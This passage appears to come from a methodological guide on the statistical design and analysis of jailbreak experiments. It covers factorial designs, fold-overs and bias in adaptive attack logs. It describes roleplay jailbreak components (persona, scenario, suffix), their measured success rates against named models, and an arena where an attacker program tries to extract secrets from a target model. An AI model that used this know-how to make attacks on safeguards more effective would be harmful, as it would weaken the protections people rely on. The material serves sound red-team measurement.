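Percentage points are better for deciding what to fix first, because they measure how many additional attacks succeed. Log-odds are better for comparing models with very different success rates, and often for predicting the result of an untested combination. For attackers who make many attempts, log(−log(1 − *p*)) is a useful third scale. If all requests in a run have the same chance of success, allowing *n* independent attempts adds log *n* to every run's value on that scale, so effects and interactions don't change with the number of attempts.

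### Success rates near 0% and 100%

When almost every trial fails, each one provides little information about the log-odds. The amount is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so a tester needs about 25 times as many trials at 1% as at 50% to get the same standard error. For rates measured in percentage points, the usual interval can be far too narrow. After 0 successes in 100 trials, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty, while Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 3.7%.

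A 0% success rate in every condition does not show that a feature has no effect. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, all four versions of one attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o. The differences between versions were therefore zero, but the attack may have been too weak for the choice of version to matter.

A run with no successes has log-odds of minus infinity, and one with no failures has log-odds of plus infinity. Statisticians call the general problem separation, which occurs when some combination of factors predicts success or failure perfectly. Suppose that 0 of 100 trials succeed without a persona and 30 of 100 succeed with one. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate of the persona's effect. Many programs report a huge estimate with an even larger standard error, so the *p*-value can be close to 1 even though the difference is obvious. In the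 image study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no successes in one condition, and the researchers treated the resulting contrast as only descriptive.

The statistician David Firth proposed a remedy in 1993. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood, log *L*. Firth's version maximises

log *L* + ½ log |*I*|,

where |*I*| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about the coefficients. The extra term falls towards minus infinity as a coefficient becomes extreme, so the estimates stay finite. When the model has as many coefficients as runs, the method amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to each run. In the example, the persona's estimated effect becomes 4.5 in log-odds. That figure depends heavily on the added half success, so the tester should report the raw counts beside it and calculate the interval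 from the penalised likelihood, not as the estimate plus or minus two standard errors.

Bayesian models can use a prior distribution for the same purpose. *Same Model, Different Weakness* gave each coefficient a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2, which puts 95% of the prior probability on odds ratios between about 1/50 and 50. Pixtral's ratio of 72 lies outside that range. With plenty of data the prior would hardly affect such an estimate, but with few successes it would pull the coefficient noticeably towards zero.

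### When there are as many effects as runs

Eight runs give eight success rates, from which the model estimates eight numbers: an average and seven effects. It therefore reproduces every rate exactly and leaves no degrees of freedom, or spare comparisons, for checking its fit. If one prompt was badly worded and its success rate came out 20 points too low, the model would spread that error over the seven effects, and the fit would not reveal it. Repeating the trials wouldn't help, since they would use the same badly worded prompt.

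A tester can check a model with fewer terms against the observed success rates. In the roleplay experiment, a model with only the three main effects leaves four degrees of freedom. It predicts a success rate of under 3% for the bare request and 29.5% for the scenario alone, but the actual rates are 13.9% and 19.3%, so the tester would see that the model is missing something. This check is impossible in the eight-run array for seven features because the main effects take up every degree of freedom.

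Lenth's method, which Russell Lenth published in 1989, is for experiments with no other estimate of error. It assumes that most of the true effects are zero. Suppose the seven estimates, in points, are 24.0, 3.0, −2.1, −1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6.

1. Ignoring signs, take the median and multiply it by 1.5, because the median size of pure noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation. This gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.
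2. Drop every effect larger than 2.5 times that number, here 5.6, and repeat the calculation. Without the 24.0, the median is 1.35 and the estimated standard error is 2.0.
3. Multiply by a value from the *t* distribution with a third as many degrees of freedom as there are effects. For seven effects it is 3.76, so the threshold is 7.6 points.

Only the effect of 24.0 stands out. Real effects also raise the median, which is why the threshold for the roleplay effects was so high. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the largest effect there is 1.46, below the threshold of 1.8.

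A jailbreak tester usually has repeated trials and can get a standard error from them, so Lenth's method is mainly useful as a check. If Lenth's standard error is much larger than the one from the trials, either many effects are real or something has affected all the trials in a run together, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

### More trials do not remove aliasing

Chen (2026) proves in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* that adding trials to each run of any regular fraction doesn't remove the aliases from an estimate. Suppose a tester puts all 800 trials into the half of the roleplay experiment that contains P, S, U and PSU. The persona's estimate would be 26.1 points, with an interval of about 20.5 to 31.7, which excludes the true 18.5. With 8,000 trials, the interval would shrink to about 24.3 to 27.9.

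Running only a fraction of the full design doesn't make the estimates more precise. Chen shows that each run gets more trials but also carries more weight in the estimate, and the two cancel out. If the aliased effects vary between trials, the true variance, averaged over the possible fractions, is slightly lower than for the full design, but the usual standard error doesn't reflect this.

Chen also proposes an alternative for a tester who has run the full design and is willing to assume that the aliased effects are zero, which is to estimate the effect separately in each fraction and give the more precise estimates more weight. For the roleplay persona, with 100 trials per run, this would change the estimate from 18.5 to 19.4 and narrow the interval by less than 1%, which is too little to justify the assumption, since it is false here. The interval narrows more when outcomes are much more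 variable in one fraction than in another. Chen warns against using a preliminary test to choose between the two estimates, because the resulting 95% interval can then contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Analysing a partially aliased design

In the 12-run Plackett–Burman design, no main effect is identical to an interaction, so a regression can include some of both. It can't include everything, because eleven features have 55 two-factor interactions and 12 runs leave only 11 degrees of freedom after the average. In 1992, Michael Hamada and Jeff Wu proposed using heredity to limit the search:

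1. For each feature, fit models that may contain all the main effects and that feature's interactions, and keep the terms of the best one.
2. Search again among the terms kept so far and all the main effects.
3. Add interactions that involve at least one feature with a main effect in the current model, search again, and repeat from step 2 until the model stops changing.

Their best-known example is an experiment on the fatigue life of repaired castings that tested seven factors in 12 runs. Polishing alone explained 45% of the variation in log lifetime. Adding the interaction between polishing and the final treatment raised this to 89%, although the final treatment had almost no main effect.

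The approach would also work for the roleplay parts in the 12-run design, if chance error were small. An analysis of main effects alone gives false effects to the eight useless features, but the three features with real effects still have the largest estimates. A regression on those three and their two-factor interactions recovers the true main effects of 18.5, 26.7 and 30.5 points. In that design, leaving out the three-factor interaction shifts only the average. Five degrees of freedom remain for checking the fit.

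With several real interactions, or more noise, quite different models can fit a 12-run experiment almost equally well. In that case, the tester should list all of these models instead of only the best one. Intervals from the selected model are also too narrow if the tester calculates them without accounting for the search that produced it. Chen's preliminary test has the same problem.

### Inference from random assignment

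The logistic and mixed models assume a particular mathematical form for the data. Another approach relies on the fact that the tester assigned the runs at random. It gives each trial a potential outcome under every run, of which the tester observes only one, and treats these outcomes as fixed. Chance enters only through the assignment. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* developed this approach for regular fractions, and Chang and Li extended it to Plackett–Burman designs in June 2026. Their version makes three assumptions:

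- A trial's outcome depends only on its own run, and each run has only one version. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Carry-over between conversations violates the first part, and using several wordings without recording them violates the second.
- The tester has assigned trials to runs completely at random, with a fixed number in each.
- Each run has at least two trials, so that the tester can estimate the variance within it.

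If every request appears in every run, the assignment isn't completely random, and the analysis has to treat each request as a block.

Chang and Li give two kinds of interval. The Neyman interval adds up the variances within runs, much like the contrast formula above. It tends to be slightly too wide, because we cannot estimate how much the effect varies between individual trials. The Fisher interval makes the stricter assumption that a factor has exactly the same effect on every trial. For each possible size of that effect, a computer fills in the missing outcomes, reassigns the trials many times and checks whether the observed estimate would be unusual. The interval contains the sizes for which it would not be. In a biosensor experiment with ten factors and two measurements per run, the Neyman intervals excluded zero for seven factors and the Fisher intervals for only three.

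A single yes-or-no outcome can't change by 10 points, so Fisher intervals, which assume a constant effect, suit graded scores better. Testing whether a factor has any effect works for both kinds of data. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* used a related test that shuffles conditions within each prompt. Breaking the link between an image and its request lowered one model's success rate by 11.9 points (*p* = 0.0001).

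Random assignment doesn't solve aliasing either. Chang and Li define a factor's effect as its average over the design's own 12 runs, not over all 2,048 combinations of eleven features. Their estimate of that average is unbiased, but the average includes parts of the interactions. One of their examples tested seven factors for extracting microplastics from sediment in eight runs, and five of the intervals for plastic fragments excluded zero. Each main effect in that design is aliased with three two-factor interactions, so fewer than five factors may matter. The conclusions also apply only to the trials in the experiment, so generalising to new requests or wordings still requires a mixed model or the standard errors from the previous section.

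### Multiple tests and what to report

If no feature has any effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false positive. With 66 such tests, for eleven main effects and 55 interactions, the chance would be 97%. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. With seven effects, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. In the imaginary experiment with 100 trials per run, five of the seven roleplay effects, including two interactions, pass this test when measured in percentage points, but only the three main effects pass when measured in log-odds. The tester therefore has to choose the scale for the main test in advance.

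The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the effects declared real. It is less strict than methods that limit the chance of any false positive, and it suits a screening experiment whose findings will be tested again. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied it to a list of primary tests and reported the exploratory tests separately, without correction. In a jailbreak study, the primary list could consist of the main effects and any interactions the tester predicted.

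An effect can remain significant after correction for multiple tests and still have an unclear cause. In the image study, five differences remained significant after a correction across the whole paper, but the researchers could attribute only one of them to a single measured property of the images.

A report should let readers redo the analysis on another scale or with different assumptions. It needs:

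1. The design matrix, including any runs that the tester added or failed to complete.
2. The alias table. For the half of the roleplay experiment above, it would state that the persona's estimate includes the scenario–suffix interaction, and so on for the other two parts.
3. The number of successes and trials in every run, with refusals by the judge counted separately.
4. Every estimated effect with its interval, including those near zero, and a statement of whether the interval allows for new requests and new wordings.
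5. The model formula, the estimated standard deviations of the random effects and the full list of tests.

When runs share requests, readers can't recalculate the standard errors from counts per run. They need a file with one line per trial that gives the run, the request and wording identifiers, and the judge's verdict. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* includes such a file for its factorial experiment, with the labels but not the harmful answers. The researchers reproduced all five of their published contrasts and intervals from it.

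## Adding runs to separate aliased effects

The tester can find out which of two aliased effects is real by testing new combinations of prompt features, but not by running more trials of the same prompts. The number of new combinations needed depends on which explanations the first runs didn't rule out.

### Reversing columns of the eight-run array

The earlier eight-run array for seven features has the three roleplay parts in columns A, B and C and four useless features in D to G. The tester estimates an effect of −9.4 percentage points for G but can't tell whether G makes the model refuse more or the three roleplay parts interact.

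A fold-over is a second set of runs made by reversing one or more columns of the first, swapping "absent" and "present". A full fold-over reverses every column, so the prompt with all seven features becomes the bare request, and the prompt with D, E and F becomes one with A, B, C and G. This table compares a full fold-over with one that reverses only the four doubtful columns. The averages combine the first eight runs with the eight new ones.

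| Column | First eight runs | All columns reversed | Average | Only D–G reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (persona) | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| B (scenario) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| C (suffix) | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| D | 4.3 | −4.3 | 0 | −4.3 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| F | 7.6 | −7.6 | 0 | −7.6 | 0 |
| G | −9.4 | −9.4 | −9.4 | 9.4 | 0 |

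The first eight runs estimate D + AB, and the full fold-over estimates D − AB. Half the sum is the effect of D, and half the difference is the AB interaction. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) works out these sums and differences for this array.

The full fold-over doesn't help with G, because reversing all four letters of the word ABCG leaves their product unchanged. A fold-over breaks a word only if it reverses an odd number of its letters. Reversing D, E, F and G breaks ABD, ACE, BCF and ABCG, so all four false effects disappear. But it leaves AFG, BEG and CDG intact, so the persona's main effect is still aliased with the interaction between F and G. This choice makes sense only if those features have very little effect.

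A tester who doesn't suspect any particular effect should usually reverse the levels of every factor in the added runs. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that this guarantees no main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction. It also works for the 12-run Plackett–Burman design, where it requires 12 more runs.

Reversing a single column suits a developer who has to decide about one feature. If that feature is the persona, the 16 runs separate its main effect and all six of its two-factor interactions from the other main effects and two-factor interactions. Each of the other six main effects is still aliased with two two-factor interactions. Box and Hunter point out that the 128 ways of choosing columns to reverse produce only 16 different sets of prompts. For example, reversing A gives the same eight prompts as reversing D, E and G together.

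A full fold-over can fail to separate any aliased effects in a resolution IV design. In the 16-run design for seven features from the earlier section, every word has an even number of letters, so reversing all the columns reproduces the same 16 prompts. Li and Lin (2003), in *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, found that reversing one of the three generated columns cuts the number of four-letter words from seven to three. The best 32-run design has one such word, so a tester who expects to need 32 runs would do better to start with that design. Of the 77 designs that Li and Lin examined, 52 had a better fold-over than the full one.

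### Adding fewer runs

A semifold repeats half of the existing runs with one column reversed. NIST's *Alternative foldover designs* recommends considering it after a resolution IV design, when the tester wants to separate the two-factor interactions that involve one factor. In the worked case, the first eight runs and their full fold-over form such a design, and only G's effect remains in doubt. The tester can take the eight prompts without feature D and switch G in each, which brings the total to 24 runs. Every combination of persona, scenario and suffix then occurs both with and without G, so G's false effect disappears.

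The extra runs in a semifold improve precision less than the same number of runs would in a balanced design. In a worked example from NIST, adding four runs to an eight-run design for four factors separates all the two-factor interactions. With all 12 runs, the standard error of each coefficient is σ/√8, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result. A balanced 12-run design would have given σ/√12, which is 18% smaller. Still, a semifold is often a better use of runs than a full fold-over. *On the Use of Semi-folding in Regular Blocked Two-level Factorial Designs* cites Mee and Peralta's finding that a well-chosen semifold can generally estimate as many two-factor interactions as a full fold-over, which adds twice as many runs.

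The tester can also let a computer choose the runs. A D-optimal design uses the runs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, which makes the estimates in a chosen model as precise as possible overall. *Chapter 8. Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a textbook on experimental design, gives an example with five factors in eight runs. In those runs, the effects of A, B, D and the aliased interactions BC + DE appeared large. A full fold-over would have taken eight more runs and left BC and DE aliased. Adding four D-optimal runs separates them, with standard errors only about 6% to 10% larger than in a balanced 12-run design. The four runs are enough only if the effects left out of the model are negligible.

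For the eight-run array, the choices are:

| Addition | Extra runs | What it separates | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fold-over | 8 | All main effects from two-factor interactions | Two-factor interactions, in groups of three |
| Fold on one feature | 8 | That feature's main effect and two-factor interactions | The other main effects with two-factor interactions |
| Full fold-over, then a semifold | 8 + 8 | As the full fold-over, plus one feature's two-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions, some only partly |
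| D-optimal runs | Often 4 | The effects in the chosen model | Anything the model leaves out |

*Fractional Factorial with Foldover*, a tutorial from the software company Stat-Ease, follows a cyclist who tests seven bicycle settings in eight rides. The generator seems to slow the bicycle down, but a full fold-over shows that the effect comes from an interaction, which could be between any of three pairs of settings. The cyclist rules out two pairs as physically implausible, and a semifold confirms that the third, tyre pressure and gear, is responsible. A jailbreak tester should be slower to rule out interactions as implausible, since nobody has a comparably good theory of which prompt features can affect each other.

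### Combining the two halves of the roleplay experiment

The two halves of the roleplay experiment are fold-overs of each other. Adding and subtracting their estimates gives all the main effects and two-factor interactions:

| Part | P, S, U, PSU | None, PS, PU, SU | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 26.1 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 7.6 (SU) |
| Scenario | 27.7 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 1.0 (PU) |
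| Suffix | 34.8 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 4.3 (PS) |

The first half of the runs has an average success rate of 35.9% and the second half 45.3%, and the difference of −9.4 points estimates the three-factor interaction. Box and Hunter call this difference the block effect, because it also contains anything else that changed between the two groups of runs. If the tester had run the second half a week later, a change that made the model more compliant or the judge more lenient could have produced the same difference.

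Such drift is easy to overlook. The cyclist's average time rose from 70 seconds in the first session to 80 in the second and almost 85 in the third, probably because of fatigue. Li and Lin recommend including a term for the session in the analysis, but that can't separate the session's effect from an interaction aliased with it.

Reference runs, which repeat the same prompts in both sessions, can help distinguish a real interaction from drift. Suppose the tester repeats the suffix alone (26.4%) and the persona with the suffix (50.9%). If the interaction is real and nothing has drifted, both rates should stay about the same. If drift explains the whole difference, both should be about 9.4 points higher in the second session. With 100 trials per prompt in each session, the standard error of the average change is nearly 5 points, so the tester would miss a shift of that size about half the time.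 With 400 trials, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and the tester would rarely miss the shift.

Since the prompts already exist, it may be simpler to repeat the whole first half alongside the second. At 100 trials per run, this adds 400 trials. The second session is then a full factorial by itself, and the estimate of the three-factor interaction no longer depends on comparing one week with another.

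Drift can affect some prompts more than others. If a new filter lowered the success rate of every prompt with a scenario by 20 points in the second week, the scenario's estimate in that half would fall from 25.8 to 5.8. The combined analysis would then show an interaction of 11 points between the persona and the suffix, although the filter did not depend on either. Reference runs should therefore include prompts with and without each important feature.

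NIST suggests three to five control runs, with one at the start of an experiment, one at the end, and the rest spaced evenly between. For factors without a midpoint, such as a persona that is either absent or present, the experimenter has to choose a standard setting. Saving all the responses also helps. If the current judge gives last week's responses the same scores as before, any shift in the control runs' scores probably comes from the model or its filters.

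### Predicting an untested combination

A confirmation run tests whether the tester's model of the effects can predict the result for a combination that wasn't in the experiment. The tester writes down the prediction before the run. Then, as Stat-Ease's *Confirmation* explains, the tester compares the average of the new results with a prediction interval, which allows for chance in both the original estimates and the new trials.

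Suppose a tester has run only P, S, U and PSU, with 100 trials each, and assumes that there are no interactions. These are the predictions for the other four combinations, with the actual roleplay rates standing in for the results of 100 new trials each:

| New combination | Predicted | 95% prediction interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS | 45.4% | 33% to 58% | 50.5% |
| PU | 52.5% | 40% to 65% | 50.9% |
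| SU | 54.1% | 42% to 67% | 65.8% |
| None | −8.4% | Entirely below 0% | 13.9% |

Three of the four predictions pass, even though the tester's estimate of the persona's effect is 7.6 points too high. A tester who checked only PU would have been very reassured. More trials make the check stricter. With 1,000 trials of SU, the interval would be about 46% to 63%, which excludes 65.8%. The most useful combination to test is one where the rival explanations predict very different results.

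A failed prediction doesn't show what is wrong with the model or the experiment. The impossible −8.4% comes partly from adding effects in percentage points. In log-odds, the same four runs predict 6.3% for the bare request, which is possible but still less than half the actual rate. Interactions probably explain the remaining gap. Before adding them to the model, the tester should repeat a reference run to rule out drift and read some of the responses to rule out judge errors. If there is no sign of either, a fold-over or a few D-optimal runs can show which interactions are missing.

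The tester should then retest the main findings on new requests, new wordings and another model, preferably changing one of these at a time. If the persona's effect disappears with new requests or new wordings, it was specific to the old ones. An effect that doesn't appear on another model may still be real on the first. The tester should also rerun some of the old material in the same session, because drift could otherwise look like a failure to generalise. Each retest needs enough trials to detect a somewhat smaller effect than the original, because effects selected for being large tend to be overestimates.

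### Stopping early with planned batches

If a tester adds runs in stages and checks the results with an ordinary significance test after each stage, every check adds another chance of a false positive. If a feature has no effect and the tester stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Adding a second batch only because the first was almost significant also raises the chance of a false positive.

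*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* describes a method that lets the tester examine the results after every batch. The tester chooses an orthogonal array of strength 3 or more before the experiment begins and repeats it in every batch. The tester also divides the factors into those of interest and "blocking" factors, such as the time or platform. Strength 3 keeps the main effects of the factors of interest separate from the effects of the blocking factors and from interactions between the two kinds.

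The method is for stopping when effects are too small to matter, so it reverses the usual null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is that the combined size of the main effects (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at least some threshold Δ. Rejecting it means concluding that the effects are negligible, so a false positive means dismissing effects that matter.

After each batch, the tester calculates an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here, it is the likelihood of the batch's estimated effect size if the true size is a chosen value below Δ, divided by its likelihood if the true size is exactly Δ. The tester multiplies the e-values together. If the null hypothesis is true, the product behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favor the gambler. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching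 $20, however long they play. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive over the whole experiment.

In 1,000 simulated experiments with up to eight batches, the method wrongly dismissed meaningful effects 5.8% of the time, which is close enough to 5% that chance could explain the difference. When the effects were negligible, it stopped after an average of 1.4 batches, compared with 7.7 for an e-value method that assigned factor levels at random. A version that chose its bets from earlier estimates had a false-positive rate of 19.6% because its statistic wasn't a valid e-value.

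The researchers also tried the method on prompts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model had to prove a standard result in statistics, that the sample mean is the best unbiased estimator of a normal mean when the variance is known. There were four two-level factors:

- whether the prompt described the model's role before or after the problem
- whether it included formulas
- whether it was long or short
- whether the role description was precise or vague

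The first two factors were the ones of interest. Each of the 16 combinations ran eight times, for 128 responses. Each response got one point for each of the six steps in the proof, minus one point per thousand tokens used.

With a threshold of 0.5, the product of the e-values passed 20 after the fourth batch, or 64 responses. Three competing procedures used the full budget without reaching a conclusion. The complete data gave effects of −0.055 for the role's position and 0.283 for formulas. Their combined size of 0.288 supports the early decision. The researchers compared the procedures on responses they had already collected, so this shows only how many responses the method could have saved.

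The threshold allows larger changes than its value suggests, because the paper codes levels as −1 and +1, which makes each effect half the change in score from low to high. Including formulas therefore raised the score by about 0.57 points, and the threshold corresponds to a combined change of a full point, which some testers would not call negligible.

The method also assumes normally distributed errors, which is a poor approximation for success-or-failure data when a batch contains only a few successes. And it tests only main effects. If a persona raises the success rate by 30 points with a scenario and lowers it by 30 without one, its main effect is zero, so a tester could stop early and dismiss a feature that matters a great deal. Stopping when a feature clearly does have an effect requires a different e-value, for the null hypothesis of no effect, but the tester can still multiply the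 e-values across batches and use the threshold of 20.

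## Attackers that adapt to the model's answers

All the designs so far assume that the tester fixes the list of prompts before the first trial. Most determined attackers instead revise their prompts in response to the model's answers, as do many automated attacks. Logs of these attacks can contain thousands of prompts with different features, but analysing them like the results of a factorial experiment can make a feature that helps jailbreaks succeed look as if it hinders them.

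### What adaptation does to the data

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the model's responses, keeps the most promising prompts and revises them. The attacker can be a person, a search program or a language model, and some language-model attackers are trained further during the attack.

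The loop breaks several assumptions of a factorial experiment:

- Nobody assigns the features. The attacker chooses them after seeing how the model has responded so far.
- The columns become correlated. An attacker who succeeds with a persona and a scenario together tends to keep both. Suppose each appears in half of 40 prompts, and 36 of the prompts have either both or neither. The correlation is then 0.8, which makes the standard errors of the two effects about 1.7 times as large as in a balanced design. If the two always appear together, no analysis can separate them.
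- Trials depend on earlier trials. The text of each prompt reflects previous answers, and in a continuing conversation the model sees those answers too.
- Easy requests drop out. Attackers usually stop working on a request once it succeeds, so later attempts are mostly on hard requests.

A design can lose its balance quickly. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research program that searches for many kinds of failure, including harmful answers, factual errors and excessive refusals. In one run of 99 tests, the program first tried 12 risk categories once each and found no failures. The 13th test produced a failure, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 targeted just two categories.

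### How a useful feature can look harmful

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 requests. Without feature B, half of them succeed 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Adding B raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The attacker tries every request once without B, then retries the failures with B.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, without B | 400 of 500 (80%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 450 of 1,000 (45.0%) |
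| Second attempt, with B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 450 (20%) | 180 of 550 (32.7%) |

Adding B raised the success rate on the second attempts by 10 points. With B, 32.7% of the 550 retried requests succeeded; without it, only 125 would have, or 22.7%. In the log, however, the success rate is 12.3 points lower with B than without it (32.7% versus 45.0%), because the attacker used B only on second attempts, where 82% of the requests were hard, compared with half of the first attempts.

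The paired analysis worked well for planned experiments, but here it overestimates B's effect. Only 550 requests have attempts both with and without B, and all of them failed without it, because failure triggered the second attempt. The paired success rates are therefore 0% without B and 32.7% with it. The same log thus yields two wrong estimates of B's effect, a decrease of 12.3 points and an increase of 32.7. A larger log would make both estimates more precise without correcting either.

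A mixed model could in principle correct for the difficulty of the requests, but this log provides only two success rates, which aren't enough to estimate the average difficulty, how much difficulty varies and the effect of B. The same two rates would mean that B lowers the chance of success if all requests were equally hard, but raises it if difficulty varied a lot, so the fitted effect would depend on what the analyst assumed about difficulty. Measuring each request's difficulty beforehand in separate trials would help.

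The distortion grows when attackers keep retrying. If an attacker never used B and retried every request until it succeeded, the 500 easy requests would take about 625 attempts and the 500 hard ones about 5,000. The success rate in the log would be 17.8%, although the average over requests is 45%.

### Promising options, early stopping and picking the winner

Adaptive choices bias measured success rates even when every request is equally hard. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two mild conditions, if a procedure gives more trials to options that have done well so far, the average result for each option is too low in expectation. Further trials bring a lucky early average back down towards the truth, but an option with an unlucky start gets few of them, so its average stays low.

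Their smallest example takes three trials. The attacker tries options 1 and 2 once each and gives the third trial to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tie. With true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the biases are

option 1: −½ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂
option 2: −½ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₁).

If both options have a true success rate of 40%, their observed rates average 35.2% and 32.8%. The difference between these averages comes only from the rule for breaking ties.

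The bias is usually smaller in longer experiments. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, consider an experiment with two equally good options. The experimenter splits the first half of the trials evenly and gives 90% of the second half to whichever option is ahead. With 200 jailbreak trials and a true success rate of 40%, this design would make each observed rate about 0.9 percentage points too low on average, much less than the distortion from easy requests dropping out.

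Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warn against concluding that adaptive data always understate success. Two other habits bias the rates upwards. One is stopping at a success. If an attacker tries a prompt until it first works, the expected success rate in the log is

*p* log(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*),

which is 25.6% for a prompt that really succeeds 10% of the time. The other habit is reporting the option that did best. If eight wordings all succeed 40% of the time and each gets 100 trials, the best of them will show about 47% on average. An attack log usually involves all three habits, so the direction of the overall bias is hard to predict.

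### A log that looks factorial

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena in which an attacking program and a defending program compete over a target model that holds invented secrets. The attacker tries to make the model reveal them. The bundled attacker uses a language model to write each prompt, combining three layers: a technique (such as roleplay), a context (such as an emergency) and a form of pressure (such as a deadline).

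The attacker looks for combinations of technique, context and pressure that succeed and that the defender hasn't seen, so a log with a column for each is not a designed three-factor experiment, even though it looks like one. After each round the attacker receives hints based on what has worked, and the arena also keeps a short memory of the conversation. The paper's examples alone include five techniques, four contexts and four forms of pressure, which make 80 combinations, while each battle in the main experiment had 30 rounds.

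Shen and colleagues suggest that the distribution of successful attack types shows where a defence is weak, but that distribution also depends on how often the attacker tried each type. Suppose roleplay succeeded in 8 of 20 rounds and another technique in 2 of 4. Roleplay would account for 80% of the successes despite having the lower success rate. Comparing success rates would be better, but the second technique's rate could be inflated if the attacker tried it only in conversations that were already going well.

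Many of the logs also contain too few successes for any comparison. The attacker never succeeded against seven of the 13 combinations of defence and target in the main results. Its highest success rate was 21 of 30 rounds, against the weakest defence and the smallest target model.

With a small change, the arena could run a real factorial experiment. A random number generator would choose the technique, context and pressure for each round, and the attacker would only write the text. This would weaken the attacker, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the tester wants to know.

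### Four designs and the questions they answer

In this table, a campaign is one complete attack, from the attacker's first attempt to the last.

| Design | Question |
|---|---|
| Assign features in the attacker's instructions and compare whole campaigns | How much does using the feature help an attacker who can adapt everything else? |
| Randomise features during the campaign, record the probabilities and reweight | Does adding the feature to the next prompt help? |
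| Replay finished prompts in a factorial experiment | Which parts of these particular prompts does the model respond to? |
| Screen features with static prompts, then test the finalists under adaptation | Which of many features matter enough to justify an adaptive test? |

### Comparing whole campaigns

The tester assigns each campaign to a run of the design. For a run with the persona but without the scenario, the tester instructs the attacker to use a persona in every prompt and to avoid fictional scenarios. The attacker can adapt everything else. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions to an adaptive attacker in this way. The outcome is whether the campaign succeeds within a limit on attempts, which must be the same for every run.

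Take the earlier example with feature B and at most two attempts per request, and assume the two attempts are independent for any given request. The success rates would be:

| Instruction | Campaigns that succeed |
|---|---|
| Never use B | 57.5% |
| Add B after a failure | 63.0% |
| Always use B | 67.5% |

Letting the attacker add B after a failure raises the success rate by 5.5 points, even though B seems to lower the success rate in that attacker's log.

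A feature's effect on the success of a campaign can differ from its effect on the success of a prompt, because an attacker who can't use one feature will use others. In the roleplay experiment, the persona had a main effect of 18.5 points. An attacker who always found the best available combination would use all three parts and succeed 80.2% of the time. Without the persona, that attacker would use the scenario and suffix, which succeeded 65.8% of the time. Blocking personas would therefore lower this attacker's success rate by 14.4 points.

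Attackers don't always follow their instructions, so someone should check a sample of the prompts. If some "no persona" campaigns contain a persona, the tester should still count them as "no persona" in the main analysis. An attacker is more likely to break the rule on a hard request, so removing those campaigns would leave the "no persona" group with easier requests than average.

Uncertainty should also be calculated from the variation between campaigns. Shen and colleagues ran three campaigns of 30 rounds each with the same combination of attacker, defence and target. The attacker succeeded in 6, 0 and 6 rounds. Treating the 90 rounds as independent gives a success rate of 13.3% with a standard error of 3.6 points. But the results vary more between campaigns than this standard error implies, and the standard error calculated from the three campaign success rates is 6.7 points. With only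 three campaigns, the 95% confidence interval would extend nearly 29 points on either side of the estimate, so it is almost useless. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting how much results vary across complete repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on whole campaigns, though its factors were models instead of prompt features. They tested all 49 combinations of seven models as attacker and judge against the same target, Kimi K2.6. Differences between attackers accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, and differences between judges accounted for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% could be an interaction between attacker and judge, since the attacker uses the judge's scores to choose what to try next. But with only one campaign per combination, it could equally be chance. The remainder has a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with 11.5 for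 the three repeated ACEA battles. The comparison is rough because those battles were much shorter and used other models, but chance alone could plausibly explain the remainder.

In each campaign led by GPT-5.5, the strongest attacker, the cumulative failure rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points over the last 60 or so tests. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the estimates are stable. The rate had settled within each campaign, but a second campaign with the same models might settle at a different rate.

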